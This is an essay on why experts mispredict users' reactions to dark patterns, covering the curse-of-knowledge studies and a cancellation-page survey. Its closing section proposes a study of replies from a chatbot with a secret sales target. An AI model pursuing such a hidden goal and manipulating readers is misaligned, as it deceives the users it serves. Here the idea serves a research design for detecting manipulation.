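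The ambiguous buttons on the cancellation page may have had the same effect on the experts. Once you notice that "Cancel" could mean either "end my membership" or "stop cancelling", the ambiguity seems obvious. Users who assumed the button did what they wanted saw a short, clear page. Users' ratings varied more for this screenshot than for any other, so a minority probably noticed the problem.

Camerer and colleagues asked people who knew companies' actual earnings to guess what an earlier group had predicted. Their guesses were biased towards the actual earnings, even when they were paid for accuracy. Thirteen people who learned the correct answer after each guess did no better than 19 who did not. The bias was about half as large among students who traded assets whose value depended on the earlier group's predictions. The less biased traders seem to have had a rough idea that they were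 less biased, and they traded slightly more often than the others, which moved prices in the right direction.

#### More expertise, worse predictions

The people in that experiment knew one extra fact, whereas Pamela Hinds's *The curse of expertise* (1999) is about skill, which takes longer to acquire and may be harder to set aside. In her first study, experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long novices would need for a complex task. The training provider OpenSesame describes the task as using basic voicemail functions on a mobile phone, such as saving and deleting a message.

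People who are good at a task may differ from beginners in many other ways, so Hinds varied expertise experimentally in a second study. In both studies, people with more expertise made worse predictions. She also tried techniques meant to stop people from underestimating the time, but the more expert participants were resistant to them. Researchers have tried making forecasters aware of surprises that can come up during a task. They have also tried warning people explicitly about the curse of knowledge, which did not help in a 1996 experiment by Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell.

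Expertise can distort people's judgements about novices as well as their predictions. Competition organisers often choose skilled performers as judges, but Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found evidence that expertise can make judges less accurate.

#### Whether the curse explains the survey

The curse of knowledge is a plausible explanation for the survey results, but Keleher and colleagues could not test it because the experts never gave their own ratings of the screenshots on the adjective scales, which are needed to calculate w. If the experts would have scored the cancellation page 45, their forecast of 35 and the users' score of 16 imply a w of (35 − 16) / (45 − 16), or about 0.66. If they would have scored it 30, projecting that score onto users could not have produced a forecast of 35, and the error must have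 another cause.

The survey also lacked a group of ordinary users who forecast other users' reactions. Camerer and colleagues included such a control by asking 31 students who did not know the actual earnings to guess the first group's average prediction. These guesses showed no consistent bias. If ordinary users also expected other people to dislike the screenshots more than those people actually did, the overshoot would be a general mistake about other people rather than a result of expertise.

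Even with a perfect control group, the size of the experts' error would be uncertain, because the survey offered them a raffle for a $50 gift card but no reward for accuracy. Better incentives might have made them more careful, although the earnings experiment gives little reason to expect much improvement.

### Researchers as stand-ins for users

Researchers often use experts because ordinary users miss dark patterns. In *About Engaging and Governing Strategies* (Mildner, Savino and colleagues, 2023), six human-computer interaction researchers recorded themselves carrying out everyday tasks on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter, and explained their decisions aloud. Only one had worked on dark patterns before, but all had at least two years' experience in interface research. Two members of the research team then analysed 16 hours of recordings. They found 44 of 80 known types of dark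 pattern and described five new ones.

Having researchers review the apps is a good way to find out what they contain. The more the reviewers notice, the more useful their inventory is, and it isn't meant to measure how many users would notice the same things. But Mildner and colleagues also wanted reviewers who could reflect on dark patterns and react to them. Researchers' reactions are a much less reliable guide to users than their inventory is to the apps. Mildner and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers' backgrounds may have influenced the findings.

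Keleher and colleagues argue that experts must be able to predict users' perceptions to decide whether a design is a legitimate concern. That is true for some purposes. An expert witness who testifies about what a typical customer would have understood needs to estimate accurately how much users notice. So does someone designing lessons for the public, who would leave confusing buttons out of a lesson if they expected users to spot them unaided.

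For other purposes, the requirement is too strong. A cancellation page that keeps people paying for an unwanted membership is a problem whether or not they find it deceitful, and arguably a worse one if they don't. If a regulator had time to investigate three of the 16 designs and chose those with the experts' most negative forecasts, it would find two of the three that users dislike most, the imitation download button and the offer in place of a ticket confirmation. Its third choice would be the cancellation page, which users rated more favourably than almost any other design. But if the regulator were looking for tricks that people fail to notice, the cancellation page might be the best of the three to investigate. To find such tricks, it would need to compare experts' own views of a design with views collected from users, because asking experts for both would hide the difference.

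### Forecasting reactions to chatbot replies

A similar survey could use chatbot replies instead of screenshots. Suppose researchers collect 40 replies about the extended warranty, half from a chatbot with a secret sales target and half from an honest one. They show each reply to 200 ordinary readers and 20 experts. Both groups say whether they find it manipulative and estimate what percentage of ordinary readers will say so.

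With these answers, researchers could compare each expert's forecast with the actual percentage and with the expert's own label. They could also use the readers' forecasts to check whether experts are worse at this than other people. In the invented example at the start, the experts forecast too much suspicion of the friendly reply and too little of the plain one. Such errors could cancel out in an average over all 40 replies, so the researchers would have to report the hidden-target and honest replies separately.
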